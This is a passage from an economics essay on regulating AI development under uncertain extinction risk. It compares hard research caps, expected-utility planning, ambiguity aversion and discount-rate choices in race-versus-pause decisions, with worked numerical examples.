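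The regulator in this model has a single probability that the technology is harmful and calculates the cap by maximising expected payoffs. It is pessimistic only about the firm's information and motives. A regulator who took this approach in the worked example would still use the averaged risk of 4.39%, so the model does not support putting extra weight on the high hazard.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which presents an earlier model by the same economists, explains why the cap has to be a hard one. In that model, only the firm learns, and the policy with the best guarantee combines a fixed fee for risky research, no further tax up to a quota, and a ban beyond it. Without a quota, for example under a tax proportional to the amount of research, the worst case starts with a period in which the firm learns nothing. After that, bad news could arrive at any time,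 and as long as none does, the firm stays just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator would stop. Society's losses can then be unbounded, even if both sides are averse to risk. Any policy that treats survival as evidence of safety carries this danger, because a firm that bears little of the harm needs less evidence to continue.

### The reply from expected utility

Defenders of plain averaging can point out that extinction is equally bad whether it came from a known hazard or an unknown one. Suppose a society can choose between two AI systems with the same benefits. One carries a known 4.6% risk of extinction, and the other carries the uncertain hazard of the worked example, which averages 4.39%. The planner with a logarithmic φ treats the second as a 5.07% risk and chooses the first. This choice raises the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points in return for knowing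 the odds more precisely.

Like the mean hazard, the logarithmic rule can also give one terrible case more weight than its probability warrants. If any case, however unlikely, makes extinction certain, the planner refuses to race at all. This is a practical problem for AI because opinions about its risks vary so widely. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that the 25th and 75th percentiles of experts' and forecasters' estimates of extreme AI risks differ by a factor of about 100.

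Ambiguity aversion can also make plans unstable. In the run-length model with log utility, the logarithmic planner makes the same choices as a planner who uses the mean hazard, and keeps postponing the end of the run as survival lowers that mean. Planners who maximise expected welfare stick to their original plan.

A planner who thinks extinction is worse than the loss of everyone's remaining welfare can give it a value below zero, without adding a second function. In the worked example with 10% growth, a value of −38, about 12% of the value of pausing in size, is enough to make pausing better than racing. This approach treats known and unknown hazards alike, and it makes the ethical judgment explicit so that others can dispute it.

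*The Economics of p(doom)* offers a reason for such a judgment. Human reproduction hedges against individual deaths, but nothing hedges against extinction, so humanity may be less willing to accept extinction risk than individuals are to risk their own lives. Growiec and Prettner suggest representing this extra aversion with a higher discount rate. That works badly for a one-time risk, because a higher discount rate makes the planner care less about the future that extinction would destroy. At γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% increases the acceptable risk from 0.22% to 0.28%.

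The remaining objection is that the 10% is a guess. An expected-utility planner can vary the guess and see whether the decision changes. In the worked example, a planner who averages over both inputs races if the dangerous case is less likely than 5.9%. If the planner applies a logarithmic φ to the hazard, the limit falls to 4.8%. The two rules therefore disagree only when the probability of the dangerous case lies between 4.8% and 5.9%, and few people could say with confidence that their own estimate falls inside that range. A planner who judges by the worst case pauses at every probability above zero, and only evidence that rules out the high hazard would change that.
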